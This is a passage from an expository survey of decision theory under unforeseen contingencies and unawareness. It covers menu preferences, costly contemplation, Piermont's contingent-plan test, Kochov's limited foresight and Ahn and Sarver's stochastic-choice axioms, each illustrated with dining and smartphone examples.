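A defender of independence might reply that Nora has no reason to think the details favour one dish over the other, so she should treat the two cases as equally likely, value each dish at 5 and see no benefit in the coin. Epstein and colleagues would answer that if her theory of the future is only that something will happen, it is consistent with any probabilities and gives her no reason to settle on one half.

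The problem also arises for agents with more detailed theories. The investor in the first section may be sure of the probability of rain. But whether or not it rains, investing in Haiti may return 10 or −100, and the forecast doesn't help the investor decide how likely each return is.

### When does the agent expect to find out?

Nora's choices between longer menus depend on what she expects to know when she orders. Epstein and colleagues give one formula for an agent that expects to know the missing details by then, and another for an agent that expects its knowledge to still be incomplete.

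If Nora expects to know which dish she wants by the time she orders, she values a menu *x* at

*W*(*x*) = min ∫ max *u*(β) π(d*u*).

For each possible taste *u*, the maximum is the utility of the best lottery β on the menu. The integral averages these utilities using a belief π about the tastes, and the minimum is the lowest such average across all the beliefs she is willing to consider. If she considers only one belief, the formula is the additive one from the model of menus of lotteries.

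A menu with both fish and steak is worth 8 to this Nora, since she will order whichever has turned out better. Adding the coin toss to the menu doesn't help her, because it is worth only 5 under either taste. So although she violates independence, she still satisfies indifference to randomization. The formula always satisfies it, because adding mixtures doesn't raise the best utility under any taste and so doesn't change the average under any belief.

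If Nora expects to order without knowing any more than she does now, the formula is

*W*(*x*) = ∫ max min *u*(β) μ(d*U*).

Here *U* is a coarse contingency, such as "something happens", which contains several possible tastes. She will learn which coarse contingency has occurred but not which taste within it is hers. She therefore judges each item on the menu by its lowest utility under any taste in *U*, and picks the item for which this is highest. The menu's value is the average of these utilities across coarse contingencies, weighted by μ.

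With "something happens" as the only coarse contingency, fish, steak and the menu with both are each worth 2. Adding the coin toss raises the menu's value to 5. This Nora violates indifference to randomization as well as independence, because she has to order before she knows her taste, and a mixture can protect her against the worst case better than either dish alone. If we put the minimum before the maximum instead, she would order after the details were settled, the menu with both dishes would be worth 8, and the coin would again add nothing.

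This is awkward for Kreps's proposal. If Nora expects to stay uninformed, she gains nothing from having both fish and steak on the menu, even though she knows that her view of the future is incomplete. Her wish for flexibility among ordinary dishes therefore doesn't distinguish her from someone who knows exactly what she will want. The same would be true of Jonas if his surprises came after he had ordered, but Nora would want the coin and he wouldn't.

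In Ghirardato's model, the investor sees a set of possible payoffs for Haiti in each kind of weather, but Ghirardato had to assume those sets. According to Epstein and colleagues, their formula with coarse contingencies is one way to derive such sets from the agent's choices, for an agent that always looks at the worst payoff.

Both formulas require the agent to be certain which prize will turn out worst, and the formula with coarse contingencies also requires it to be certain which will turn out best. Epstein and colleagues admit that these assumptions are "excess baggage". When the agent expects the details to be settled, we can't work out from its choices between menus exactly which beliefs it considers, only the smallest set that would explain those choices. The weights on the coarse contingencies are unique, but to find them we have to ask the agent to rank lotteries over menus as well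 as menus.

### An agent that wants the coin tossed early

*A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2010) describes someone with the opposite preference. We will toss a coin to decide which of two restaurants to take Iris to. The seafood restaurant serves tuna and salmon, and the steak restaurant serves filet mignon and ribeye. We can ask her before the toss what she would order at each restaurant, or let her order after it, when she knows where she is going.

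Iris may well prefer to know first which restaurant she is going to. If she finds it tiring to work out what she likes, she won't want to compare tuna with salmon and then end up at the steak restaurant. Ergin and Sarver call this preference *aversion to contingent planning*.

Suppose that one kind of fish is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0, but she would have to think to find out which is which. The same goes for the two steaks. Before she has thought about it, each dish is worth 5 on average. Thinking about her taste in fish costs her 3, and so does thinking about her taste in steak. The table shows what each situation is worth, after subtracting the cost of thinking:

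| What Iris thinks about | Seafood restaurant | Steak restaurant | Orders for both before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fish | 7 | 2 | 4½ |
| Steak | 2 | 7 | 4½ |
| Fish and steak | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If she knows where she is going, she thinks about the dishes there, and either restaurant is worth 7. If she has to order for both, thinking about either isn't worth the effort. Knowing which fish she prefers would improve her meal by 5, but only if the coin sends her to the seafood restaurant, so the average gain is 2½, less than the 3 she loses in effort. She therefore orders without thinking, and the mixed menu is worth only 5. This again violates independence, which implies that mixing two menus worth 7 each gives a menu worth 7.

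The formula for such an agent is

*V*(*x*) = max { E[ max E(*U*(β) | *G*) ] − *c*(*G*) }.

*G* is a way of thinking about the decision, and *c*(*G*) is its cost. After thinking, the agent knows the expected utility E(*U*(β) | *G*) of each lottery β and picks the best one on the menu. The outer maximum means that the agent chooses the most worthwhile way of thinking for that menu. Ergin and Sarver prove that a ranking has this representation exactly when it satisfies order, a strong form of continuity, monotonicity and two new axioms.

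One of the new axioms, *aversion to contingent planning*, requires that if *A* is at least as good as *B*, then *A* is also at least as good as any mixture of the two. The other, *independence of degenerate decisions*, applies when the agent's choice from a menu counts only with some probability and the agent otherwise gets a fixed lottery. Replacing that lottery with another must not change how the agent ranks the menus. How much thinking is worthwhile depends on the chance that the choice will count, but not on what the agent gets if it doesn't.

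This pattern could arise even if Iris enjoyed thinking but had time to think about only one restaurant. Each restaurant would then be worth 10 to her, while the mixed menu would be worth 7½, since she would have to guess about one of the two restaurants.

It may seem odd to describe someone who finds it hard to choose between two fish as solving the harder problem of how much to think about them. Adding the effort of solving that problem to the model would create a still harder problem, and so on without end. Ergin and Sarver avoid this regress by treating their formula as an "as if" representation, so the agent doesn't have to solve any of these problems.

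The cost of thinking also affects how much an agent wants flexibility. Tuna alone is worth 5 to Iris, and she gains 2 from adding salmon to the menu. If thinking about fish cost only 1, she would gain 4, and if it cost 5 or more, she would gain nothing. So an agent may also be indifferent to having more options because working out which is best would take too much thought. Roughly, Ergin and Sarver say that one agent has lower costs of thinking than another if it prefers a menu to a fixed lottery whenever the other does.

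### Hedging or thinking?

The two agents break independence in opposite directions. Here "early" means before the agent orders, and "late" means after it has ordered and everything else has happened:

| Agent | The two menus | Each menu alone | Coin chooses the menu early | Coin lands late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | {fish} and {steak} | 3½ | 3½ | 5 |
| Iris | {tuna, salmon} and {filet mignon, ribeye} | 7 | 7 | 5 |

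When two menus are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either in Nora's case and at most as good in Iris's. An agent that always satisfied both conditions would be indifferent between the mixture and either menu. A theorem of Epstein and colleagues implies that if such an agent otherwise fits their formula with several beliefs, one belief is enough to represent its preferences, so it fits the additive model.

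Menus with a single dish are enough to tell Nora and Iris apart. Iris has nothing to decide, so she has no reason to think. Tuna and filet mignon are each worth 5 to her, and so is a coin toss between them, whenever it takes place. Nora still wants a late toss, because a hedge is useful even to someone who has no decisions left to make.

Nora also violates independence of degenerate decisions. Suppose she gets the dish she commits to if a late coin lands heads, and steak if it lands tails. Committing to fish is now worth 5 and committing to steak is worth 3½, so she prefers fish. If tails gives her fish instead, the values are reversed and she prefers steak. In both cases she prefers the dish that balances the one she gets on tails. Iris's ranking would not change.

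So choices between menus can separate hedging from costly thinking, but it doesn't follow that they can also separate an agent that cannot list the contingencies from one that has not worked out the consequences of what it knows. This is partly because we don't know what Iris is thinking about. She may be trying to remember how salmon tastes, or to think of things that could go wrong at a seafood restaurant. An agent that can add to its list by thinking, as the parties to a contract usually can, has the same reason as Iris to want the coin tossed early. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases. Ergin and Sarver show that different states and utilities can produce the same ranking of menus, so we can't tell from the ranking what the thinking is about.

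Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, models an agent that has all the relevant facts but hasn't drawn the conclusions. In his example, someone can take $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. She knows this rule and could in principle calculate the digit. If the digit isn't 1, then it isn't 1 in any logically consistent state, so a model that allows only those states treats the box as a sure $200 and can't explain why anyone would take the $100. Lipman therefore adds "impossible worlds", such as one in which the digit is 1, and derives them from how the agent's choices change with what we tell it. If it reacts differently to two logically equivalent statements, it must consider a world in which one is true and the other false. Much as Kreps (1979) asked when adding options to a menu makes no difference, Lipman asks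 when adding a statement to the agent's information makes no difference, so the same mathematics can supply states for things the agent hasn't foreseen and for things it hasn't worked out. But the model excludes agents like Iris, who have a fixed amount of time to think. Such an agent might have time to infer a second fact from a first, or a third from the second, but not the third from the first. Lipman suggested that we might instead measure how much effort computation takes by seeing how an agent's states change with the options it is offered.

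A person who doesn't know the digit may hedge as Nora does. Suppose one bet pays if the digit is odd and another if it is even. If the person has no firm view of which is more likely, she may prefer to let a late coin toss choose between the bets, even though she can easily list all ten digits. So a person who wants a late toss may not have worked out the consequences, and it is also possible to want an early toss without having listed the contingencies.

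### A full list without firm probabilities

Neither preference proves that the agent has a limited mind. Someone may want an early toss because she has to make a decision before a late one would take place. Ergin and Sarver cite the economist Jan Mossin's example of a person who must decide how much to save this year before learning next year's income. She obeys expected utility and has no trouble thinking, yet her ranking of income lotteries can violate independence in the same direction as Iris's choices. A diner who has to buy the wine before dinner will also want to know whether she is going to the seafood or the steak restaurant. If the right wine adds 4 to the value of her evening, a late toss lowers that value by 2 on average.

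Another, more familiar explanation for preferring a late toss is uncertainty about probabilities. The person who bets on Ellsberg's second urn knows that the ball will be red or black, but she would still welcome the coin because she doesn't know what probabilities to use. Nora, too, could have thought of both tastes without being able to say how likely they are. Epstein and colleagues accept this explanation and say that their formula with several beliefs suits an agent that foresees every state but is unsure of the probabilities. The formula with coarse contingencies might describe an agent that has the complete list in mind and expects only a vague signal about which state is true.

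They see this as a link between the two ideas, since an incomplete description of the future is one reason for not having firm probabilities. That seems right, but it means we can infer from a wish to hedge only that someone lacks firm probabilities, not that their list of contingencies is incomplete. Nora's case therefore only partly meets the request for an Ellsberg-like example. The axioms forbid her behaviour, and it is a reasonable response to unforeseen contingencies, but it is also a reasonable response to an ordinary urn.

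Dekel and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty in their survey. They wanted to model an agent that struggles to translate its options into payoffs and dislikes this. But they couldn't see how to distinguish it from an agent that translates the options easily and is then cautious about the payoffs. Their example is a cautious agent that judges a menu by its worst state. It looks averse to unforeseen contingencies, but the formula for how it values menus closely resembles existing models of people who know the possible states but not their probabilities. They wondered whether it was impossible to make the distinction precise.

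Nor can we tell from an agent's obedience to the axioms whether its view of the future is complete. Jonas knows that he can't list his surprises, but he is confident that one will make steak the better choice at a fifth of his dinners, so he has no use for a hedge and satisfies independence. Ruth also satisfies it, though she only acts as if she had payoffs in mind. In the model of costly thinking, independence means that a single way of thinking can explain all of an agent's choices between menus, but it may be a very shallow one. An agent with both Nora's and Iris's motives might also be indifferent to when the coin lands, if what it gains from the hedge equals what it loses by having to plan for both menus.

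To distinguish an agent that lacks probabilities from one whose list of possible events is incomplete, we need choices that depend on which events the agent can describe. Kochov looked for such choices in how agents treat contingent plans.

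## Can refusing every contingent plan show that an agent knows its list is incomplete?

Hal will need a new smartphone in six months, but his mother, Avril, will buy it for him, and he has to tell her today what to get. If he has heard of all the phones and is only unsure of their prices, he can write her a contingent plan, such as "buy *x* if it costs less than *y*, and otherwise buy *y*". She will then buy what he would have bought. But if he suspects that a phone he has never heard of will be on sale by then, he can't be sure that any plan he writes will get him the best phone, because he can't name the unfamiliar one in it.

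Both versions of Hal want to delay the choice, but only the first stops wanting to once he can write a plan. Piermont bases a test on this difference. He argues that if an agent can write any contingent plan and would still rather pay to choose later, it must know that it may be unaware of something. Kreps had made a similar argument about contracts, but Piermont starts from a formal description of what the agent knows and can think about, and proves which plans it will accept.

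### What waiting is worth

Suppose phone *x* is worth 10 to Hal in state 1 and nothing in state 2, phone *y* is worth nothing in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and waiting costs 1. The plan "*x* in state 1, *y* in state 2" is worth 10 in either state. If Hal waits, he gets the same phone in each state but nets only 9. So if he is merely uncertain about which state will occur, he takes the plan, however likely he thinks each state is.

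Now suppose he also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a phone he can't name will turn up and be worth 20 to him. The plan is still worth 10, but waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 11, so he waits. He would pay up to 2 for the chance to choose later.

These probabilities only illustrate the argument. Piermont's results don't use probabilities, and his agent just considers some things possible and others not. In practice, though, the strength of the suspicion matters. If Hal thought the chance of an unnamed phone was only 5 percent, waiting would be worth 10.5 before the cost of 1, so he would commit to the plan even though he knows his list may be incomplete.

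Piermont argues in his footnotes that the results still hold even if the agent weighs the states by their probabilities. The agent doesn't care what a plan prescribes for an event it gives probability zero, so such an event doesn't stop it from committing. But if it gives positive probability to discovering new options, it does care what the plan prescribes for that discovery.

### Acceptable plans

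In Piermont's model, an agent writes a plan at a first date. By a second date it has learned more and may have become aware of new options. A plan is a finite list of clauses, each pairing a condition with an option. The agent will later know exactly one of the conditions to be true. The plan is *acceptable* if the agent knows at the first date that, whichever clause applies, that clause's option will be available and the agent won't by then know of one it prefers.

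A plan can be acceptable without picking the best option in every state. Suppose the first of three phones is best in state 1, the second in state 2 and the third in state 3, and Hal will learn only whether state 1 has occurred. The plan "the first phone in state 1, otherwise the second" is acceptable. It gives him the wrong phone in state 3, but even if he had waited, he couldn't have told state 3 from state 2. "The second phone whatever happens" is not acceptable, because in state 1 he would know that he wanted the first.

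Piermont proves that a fully aware agent always has an acceptable plan if there are finitely many states. For each set of information it might have by the second date, the agent picks one state consistent with that information and plans to choose the best option in that state. It will never know that another option is better, because it can't rule out the state it picked, where no other option is better.

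Unawareness can make it impossible to write an acceptable plan. In Piermont's example, an agent can't yet tell which of two states it is in. Only *x* and *y* exist in the first state, and *y* is better. The second state also has *z*, which is better than both. An acceptable plan would have to prescribe *z* in the second state. If the agent is in the first state and has never heard of *z*, it can't include that instruction, so it finds every plan unacceptable.

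This agent is in the first state and has heard of both *x* and *y*, which are all that exist, but it doesn't know that there is nothing else. Piermont's converse theorem therefore shows only that if an agent with finitely many states finds every plan unacceptable, it knows that it *may* be unaware of something. If it had ruled this out, it would be aware of everything in each state it considers possible, so by the first theorem it would find some plan acceptable. Refusing every plan thus shows that an agent suspects its list is incomplete, but the suspicion may be wrong.

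Piermont distinguishes between what the agent's information implies and what the agent can think about. This distinction avoids the earlier result of Dekel and colleagues, under which an agent either is unaware of nothing or knows nothing.

### Why rankings made today are not enough

Piermont also proves that no ranking of options at a single date can reveal unawareness. If Hal ranks *x* above *y*, he may have heard of every phone or only some of them. Any transitive ranking is consistent with both possibilities, even one that leaves some pairs unranked. The observer could tell which is true only by already knowing which phones exist.

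In an appendix, Piermont turns to Kreps's menus. If a fully aware agent knows that, whatever it learns, it will find something on menu *A* at least as good as everything on menu *B*, it should like *A* at least as much as *B*. Piermont shows that the rankings we can get by completing such comparisons, with a strict preference wherever one menu strictly dominates the other, are exactly those that satisfy Kreps's axioms. So even if unforeseen contingencies cause a preference for flexibility, a fully aware and perfectly rational agent could have the same preference.

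The appendix also states that, for a fully aware agent, a menu is as good as having every option available exactly when it consists of the options that some acceptable plan prescribes. If Hal is merely uncertain, he wants to keep *x* and *y*, and his plan names *x* and *y*. What he wants to keep differs from what his plan names only if he wants to keep something that he can't put in the plan.

### Asking without naming

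A tester can't ask Hal about *z* without revealing that it exists, and even asking whether there might be phones he hasn't thought of could make him suspicious. Piermont therefore has Hal write down the plan he likes best and the smallest payment for which he would commit to it. The tester then draws an amount at random. If it is lower than the payment Hal named, he gets no money and chooses his phone later. Otherwise he receives the amount drawn, and the plan binds him.

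Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published this standard procedure in 1964. It makes stating your true price the best strategy. For the Hal who gives an unnamed phone a 20 percent chance, with utilities counted in dollars, choosing later is worth $12 and the plan is worth $10, so his true price is $2. If he asked for $3 and the tester drew $2.50, he would keep a choice worth $12 when he could have had $12.50 from the plan and the payment. If he asked for $1 and the tester drew $1.50, he would be bound to the plan and get $11.50 instead of $12.

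He also does best by reporting his best plan. Suppose he wrote "buy *x* whatever happens", which is worth 5 if the states are equally likely, and asked for the $7 that would make it as good as waiting. If the tester drew $4, he would wait and get 12. With his best plan, he would get 14.

An agent that has an acceptable plan will report it with a price of zero. The tester never has to mention an option that the agent didn't bring up, and doesn't need to know which options exist, so the procedure works even if the agent has heard of more phones than the tester. It does give a small hint, since someone offered money to give up a later choice may start to wonder what that choice could be worth.

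Hints can matter a great deal, as another of Piermont's examples shows. Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program over the summer. He knows two programming languages, C++ and Java, and she knows that a third, Haskell, would suit the job better in state 2. These are the payoffs if Hal takes the job, before any extra payment:

| Language in state 1, state 2 | Hal | Avril |
|---|---|---|
| C++, Java | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
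| C++, Haskell | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Hal could spend the summer on a project of his own, which he thinks is worth 3 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Avril can hire him to use C++ and Java if she pays him an extra 1 in state 2, and she gets 3 on average. If she mentions Haskell, he realizes how much else he might discover on his own and raises his estimate of his project to 6 and 5. She would then have to pay him an extra 3 in state 1 and would get only 2½ on average. So she doesn't mention it, although using Haskell without any extra payment would leave neither of them worse off than the contract they sign, and both of them better off in state 2.

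Avril can do better by leaving the contract incomplete. She hires Hal to use C++ in state 1 and to negotiate in state 2, and brings up Haskell only if state 2 occurs. Hal might take the gap in the contract as a sign that she is hiding something. Piermont mentions this possibility but doesn't analyse it.

Later work looks for ways to get people like Avril to speak up. In Piermont's *Eliciting Awareness* (2023), a decision-maker proposes a plan, an expert may reveal something new, and the decision-maker proposes another. Once the expert has nothing more to reveal, he or she chooses which of the proposed plans is carried out. Since the earlier plans are still available, the expert can't lose by revealing more. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), Pram and Schipper design a procurement auction that can pay a bidder for being the first to point out what the others have missed. They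 leave for future work the case of bidders who suspect that they are missing something.

### Other reasons to refuse

Hal might refuse to commit even if he has thought of everything. The table below assumes that the two states are equally likely.

| Hal's situation | Best plan | Waiting, before any cost | Most he would pay to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is only unsure of the state | 10 | 10 | 0 |
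| He suspects there is a phone he can't name | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| He dislikes writing the plan as much as losing 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| He thinks Avril will buy the wrong phone one time in five | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| The state is a mood that Avril can't check | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In three of these cases Hal would pay exactly 2, and only one of them involves unawareness. He would pay the most when he has foreseen both of his moods but can't make the plan depend on them.

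In Piermont's formal model, a plan may depend on anything the agent will know, including its own preferences, so a private mood is no obstacle. But somebody has to carry out the plan, and Piermont acknowledges in his conclusion that an agent may want to delay without being unaware of anything if it can't prove what it knows or fears that a court won't uphold the contract. He considers this the same phenomenon at a higher level, because in both cases the agent can't write a contract that does what it would have done itself. This view may be enough to predict which contracts people sign, but it doesn't help us find out whether Hal suspects his list is incomplete.

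A tester could remove some of these motives. She could pay Hal for the time he spends on the plan, or have a machine carry it out. To deal with the mood, she could let him choose later between the two phones he has named, and ask what he would pay to choose from everything on sale instead. He would pay nothing if his moods were the only reason he refused the plan, but would still pay up to 2 if he suspected that there was another phone. This test doesn't rule out the possibility that Hal simply likes having a large choice.

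Complexity is harder to remove. A plan can have only finitely many clauses. If an agent might learn any of infinitely many things, and each calls for a different option, it may find no plan acceptable even if it is fully aware. *Unforeseen contingencies* (2002), a working paper on insurance, describes a similar problem. Two people who want to share a risk can calculate their expected payoffs, but the best contract depends on so many details that no finite description comes close to covering them. They would object to every plan they could write, although they fully understand the risk.

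The person who carries out the plan may also use cruder or just different categories. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, imagine two people talking about the price of oil. One thinks in steps of 100 yuan, or $15, and the other in steps of $10. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the second person can't express. The closest they can get is "between $80 and $100", which is too narrow, or "between $70 and $110", which is too wide. If the first person wrote a plan that depended on this range, the second would sometimes carry it out incorrectly, so the first might well prefer to wait.

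The test also depends on what counts as a plan. In Piermont's model, each clause has to prescribe a particular option. But Hal could tell Avril to buy whichever phone a certain magazine ranks first that month, which might get him a phone that neither of them has heard of. The better such rules work, the less he would pay to wait, even if he is sure that he can't list all the phones.

### Missing options and missing events

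Piermont's agents can be unaware only of objects, such as phones or programming languages. Hal is unaware in this sense because he can't name a phone. Jonas, the diner who expects surprises, counts as fully aware because he can name every dish on the menu, even though he can't name the event that will make him want steak.

By the first theorem, Jonas therefore has an acceptable plan, which is "steak if I know by then that I would rather have steak, and otherwise fish". It is worth 7 to him, the same as choosing later. Maya, who has foreseen her moods, would accept the same plan.

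A tester might object that this only postpones the choice, and allow only conditions that other people can check, not ones about what the diner prefers. Jonas's best plan is then to order fish, which is worth 5, and he would pay up to 2 to choose later. If someone can check whether Maya is tired, she can write "steak if I am tired, otherwise fish", which is worth 7. She would then pay nothing to choose later, so the test works. But if nobody can check whether she is tired, her best plan is also to order fish, and she too would pay up to 2.

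So to tell Jonas from Maya, the tester has to let plans depend on every foreseen reason for a preference but not on the preference itself. To do this, the tester must already have a good idea of what the agent has foreseen, which is what the test was meant to reveal.

### Ten dollars, whatever happens

Kochov looks directly for events missing from an agent's list, using choices that unfold over time. In his earlier paper, *A Model of Limited Foresight* (2009), an investor who minds neither risk nor delay can take $10 now or one of two investments, *L* and *R*. Each investment pays $10 in total whatever happens, but the timing depends on events. *R* pays the $10 in period 2 or period 3, depending on how a first event turns out. The payments from *L* also depend on later events.

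An investor who foresees everything will see that *L* and *R* are both as good as $10 now. Suppose instead that she finds *R* as good as $10 but prefers $10 to *L*. Kochov infers that she foresees the first event but not the later ones. She doesn't see that the later payments from *L* make up for the earlier ones, so she demands a premium for a risk that *L* doesn't carry.

Auster, Kettering and Kochov (2021), in *Sequential Trading with Coarse Contingencies*, suggest why she might be so cautious. In one of their examples, an agent will receive either 12 or 10 with equal probability, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases and sees a single event. If the agent doesn't suspect it has missed anything, they assume it expects the average, 11. If it knows it may have missed something, it may count on much less.

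Nora's coin toss might show only that she didn't know the probabilities. Kochov's example avoids this problem because *L* pays $10 in every state, so unknown probabilities can't explain why an investor would reject it. An example like this needs payments at different times. If all the payments came on one date, an option that paid the same in every state would be a fixed sum, and we would learn nothing about what the investor foresees from seeing it chosen.

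Kochov calls an event foreseen only if the investor recognizes when any investment that depends on the same events yields the same result in every state. Judging one such investment correctly could be luck. He adds that she may at first think *L* worse than $10, but consider it as good as $10 once she is in period 1 and understands what is coming, whichever way the first event went. He proves that the usual models of choice over time, in which an agent works backwards from what it will want later, rule out this change and so assume that the agent foresees everything.

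Kochov's investor cares what happens in events she hasn't foreseen, because she knows her view is incomplete. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, studies the opposite case. An agent that assigns probability zero to a revolution doesn't care what a bet pays if there is a revolution, but does care what it pays if there isn't. In Schipper's model, an agent that is unaware of the revolution cares about neither payoff.

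Someone might reject *L* for other reasons. She may have thought of every event but not added up the payments correctly, like the person who hadn't worked out the 10,000th digit of √2. She may also doubt that the later payments will arrive. Comparing *L* with a fixed payment due equally late would help rule out this doubt, but not a failure of arithmetic.

Piermont made a more basic objection to a working version of Kochov's paper. The investments that the investor is ranking already include the events she supposedly isn't aware of, so he thinks this is a model of misinterpretation rather than unawareness. The tester also has to know the true list of events to be sure that *L* always pays $10, so the tester can't use this method on an agent that is aware of more than the tester is.

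Unawareness and ambiguity may also be less separate than Kochov's definition makes them. In *Ambiguity and awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2021) argue that we can model ambiguous information as the result of limited awareness. In the oil example, suppose the person who thinks in dollars gives "between $80 and $100" a probability of 20 percent and "between $70 and $110" a probability of 35 percent. Then "between 500 and 700 yuan" has a probability somewhere from 20 to 35 percent. Kochov can still show that some choices don't come from ambiguity about foreseen events, but an agent's probabilities may be vague because of what it can't describe.

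### Betting on a discovery

Another approach gives the agent a way to refer to whatever it has missed. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, working paper 2014, published 2017) adds a consequence called "none of the above" to the agent's list. In its example, a patient can take either of two medicines. Each has two known outcomes, success and failure, which makes four states. If each may also have an effect that nobody has thought of, there are nine states.

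The patient can't fully describe the five new states, but she can bet on them. Karni and Vierø allow only bets that people will be able to settle, such as one that pays $100 if either medicine turns out to have an unknown effect. She can also accept a promise to deliver the unknown consequence, whatever it is, if someone discovers it. But nobody can promise to deliver it in a state where no one discovers anything, because there would be nothing to deliver.

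They show that under suitable axioms the patient maximizes expected utility, with one extra number for the utility of the unknown. This number is high if she finds the unknown exciting and low if she fears it. A patient who fears it may choose an old medicine that she thinks is less likely to surprise her over a new one that has done better in tests.

Such bets would show how likely Hal thinks he is to discover a better phone, which Piermont's price doesn't. Hal would pay up to 2 to wait if he thought there was a 20 percent chance of an unnamed phone worth 20. He would pay the same for a 10 percent chance of one worth 30, or a 40 percent chance of one worth 15. But a $100 bet that he will discover a better phone would be worth $20 to him in the first case, $10 in the second and $40 in the third.

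The disadvantage is that offering the bet gives Hal the idea. Piermont points out that Karni and Vierø also need to know what the agent is aware of before they can set up their model, because "none of the above" is undefined until the other contingencies are listed.

An agent's suspicion that its list is incomplete can grow or shrink when it makes a discovery. Karni and Vierø suggest that explorers who found a new region of the Earth had fewer left to find, while the discovery of the structure of DNA made biologists more aware of how much they didn't know. Hearing about Haskell likewise increased Hal's suspicion. His price for committing therefore reflects his state of mind on the day we ask, and may be higher after he has learned more.

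### Plans that the agent expects to change

In Karni and Vierø's model, the agent's awareness grows only once. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the model to many periods, and the agent may discover new consequences in any of them. A discovery may change both what the agent can choose and what it wants, so no contingent plan it makes now is sure to remain optimal.

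Vierø's agent makes plans anyway. It estimates its future utility, given what it can describe today, and chooses the plan that looks best. Its plans are consistent as long as it looks forward. After a discovery it may change course, but it still thinks the old plan was right given what it knew at the time. So a detailed plan doesn't show that an agent thinks its list is complete. Piermont's test depends instead on how much we would have to pay the agent to give up the right to change its plan.

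Some agents would give up that right for little in return even though they know they are missing something. Mace, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that advanced AI systems may do so under strategic pressure. An agent can gain an advantage over rivals who know it is committed, which gives it a reason to commit early, before it has thought of everything that matters.

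Others would give it up because they suspect nothing. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) tell the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, not realizing that people would breed them to collect it. Some of the snakes escaped, and he learned what he had overlooked only when the city had more cobras than before. In their model, an agent acts on the causal theories it currently believes and doesn't anticipate evidence that none of them can explain. Such a governor would have signed a contract to keep paying the bounty and asked for nothing in return.

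## Can later choices expose what the agent overlooked?

Leo has never imagined wanting anything but fish and doesn't suspect that he has overlooked anything, so we can't detect the oversight from his plans or his choice of menu. But if he later orders steak, we learn that he had failed to foresee something. Ahn and Sarver develop this idea by comparing how an agent ranks menus now with how often it later picks each option.

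### Expected and realized tastes

In the first stage of their model, the agent ranks menus of lotteries by the additive formula of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, with finitely many tastes. The agent acts as if it expects to have one of these tastes later.

In the second stage, we observe how often the agent picks each item from each menu. Ahn and Sarver explain these frequencies with a model by Gul and Pesendorfer, in which chance determines the agent's taste on each occasion and the agent picks the best item under that taste. If there are no ties, the probability of choosing item *p* from menu *A* is

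λ(*p*, *A*) = Σ μ(*t*),

where μ(*t*) is the probability of taste *t*, and the sum runs over the tastes under which *p* is the best item on *A*. If several items tie for best, the agent picks one of them at random. The tastes in this second formula are the realized ones.

The two lists might have nothing in common. Two axioms connect them:

1. If adding *p* to *A* makes the menu strictly better, the agent sometimes chooses *p* from the larger menu.
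2. If the agent sometimes chooses *p* from the larger menu, and would still do so after any small enough change to *p* or the other items, then adding *p* to *A* makes the menu strictly better.

The condition about small changes rules out ties. A diner offered two identical bottles of water may take either, but she wouldn't mind losing one. If we made one bottle slightly worse, she would stop taking it.

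Ahn and Sarver prove that if each kind of data fits its own formula, both axioms hold exactly when a single list of tastes, with one set of probabilities and utilities, explains both kinds of data. Their proof uses a menu that contains a different best lottery for each taste, expected or realized. They construct each lottery by starting with equal probabilities for all prizes and shifting them slightly in the direction that increases utility most under that taste. If the agent expects a taste that never occurs, the agent values the menu less without that taste's best lottery but never chooses it, which violates the first axiom. If a taste occurs that the agent didn't expect, the agent sometimes chooses that taste's best lottery but would have valued the menu just as much without it, which violates the second.

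### Telling Maya from Jonas

Later choices also show the probabilities that rankings of menus leave undetermined. Maya, who wants steak when she is tired, and Jonas, who wants it when something unexpected comes up, rank all menus the same way. But Maya orders steak at half of her dinners and Jonas at a fifth of his. For both of them, getting steak instead of fish in the steak state adds 2 to the value of a menu. Dividing this by the frequencies shows that, when each wants steak, it is better than fish by 4 for Maya and by 10 for Jonas.

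We now know that Jonas's reason for wanting steak is rarer and stronger than Maya's, but not whether he could have named it in advance. A diner with an equally rare and strong reason that she could easily describe would choose as Jonas does at both stages.

The method also assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct. Suppose Jonas wrongly believed that surprises would come up at half of his dinners and that steak would then be better by only 4. He would rank menus as before and still order steak at a fifth of his dinners, so we would wrongly infer a belief of one fifth and a gain of 10. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that they choose the beliefs that match the observed frequencies, and argue that observed choices are a better benchmark than an arbitrary rule about utilities. Le Yaouanq (*Anticipating preference reversals*, 2015) points out that this freedom to choose the beliefs is why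 such weak axioms are enough. The axioms test whether the agent has left out a taste altogether, not whether it has judged the probabilities correctly.

### An unexpected salad

Clara is booking a dinner and expects to want steak. She is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that also serves salad. At restaurants that serve both, she orders salad one time in five. She would still do so if the salad were slightly worse, so she isn't just choosing between dishes she likes equally.

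Clara violates the second axiom but not the first. Ahn and Sarver prove that the first axiom holds exactly when the agent has an *unforeseen contingencies representation*, in which every expected taste is also realized but some realized tastes may be unexpected. Clara acted as if she were certain to want steak, but she turns out to want steak with probability 4/5 and salad with probability 1/5.

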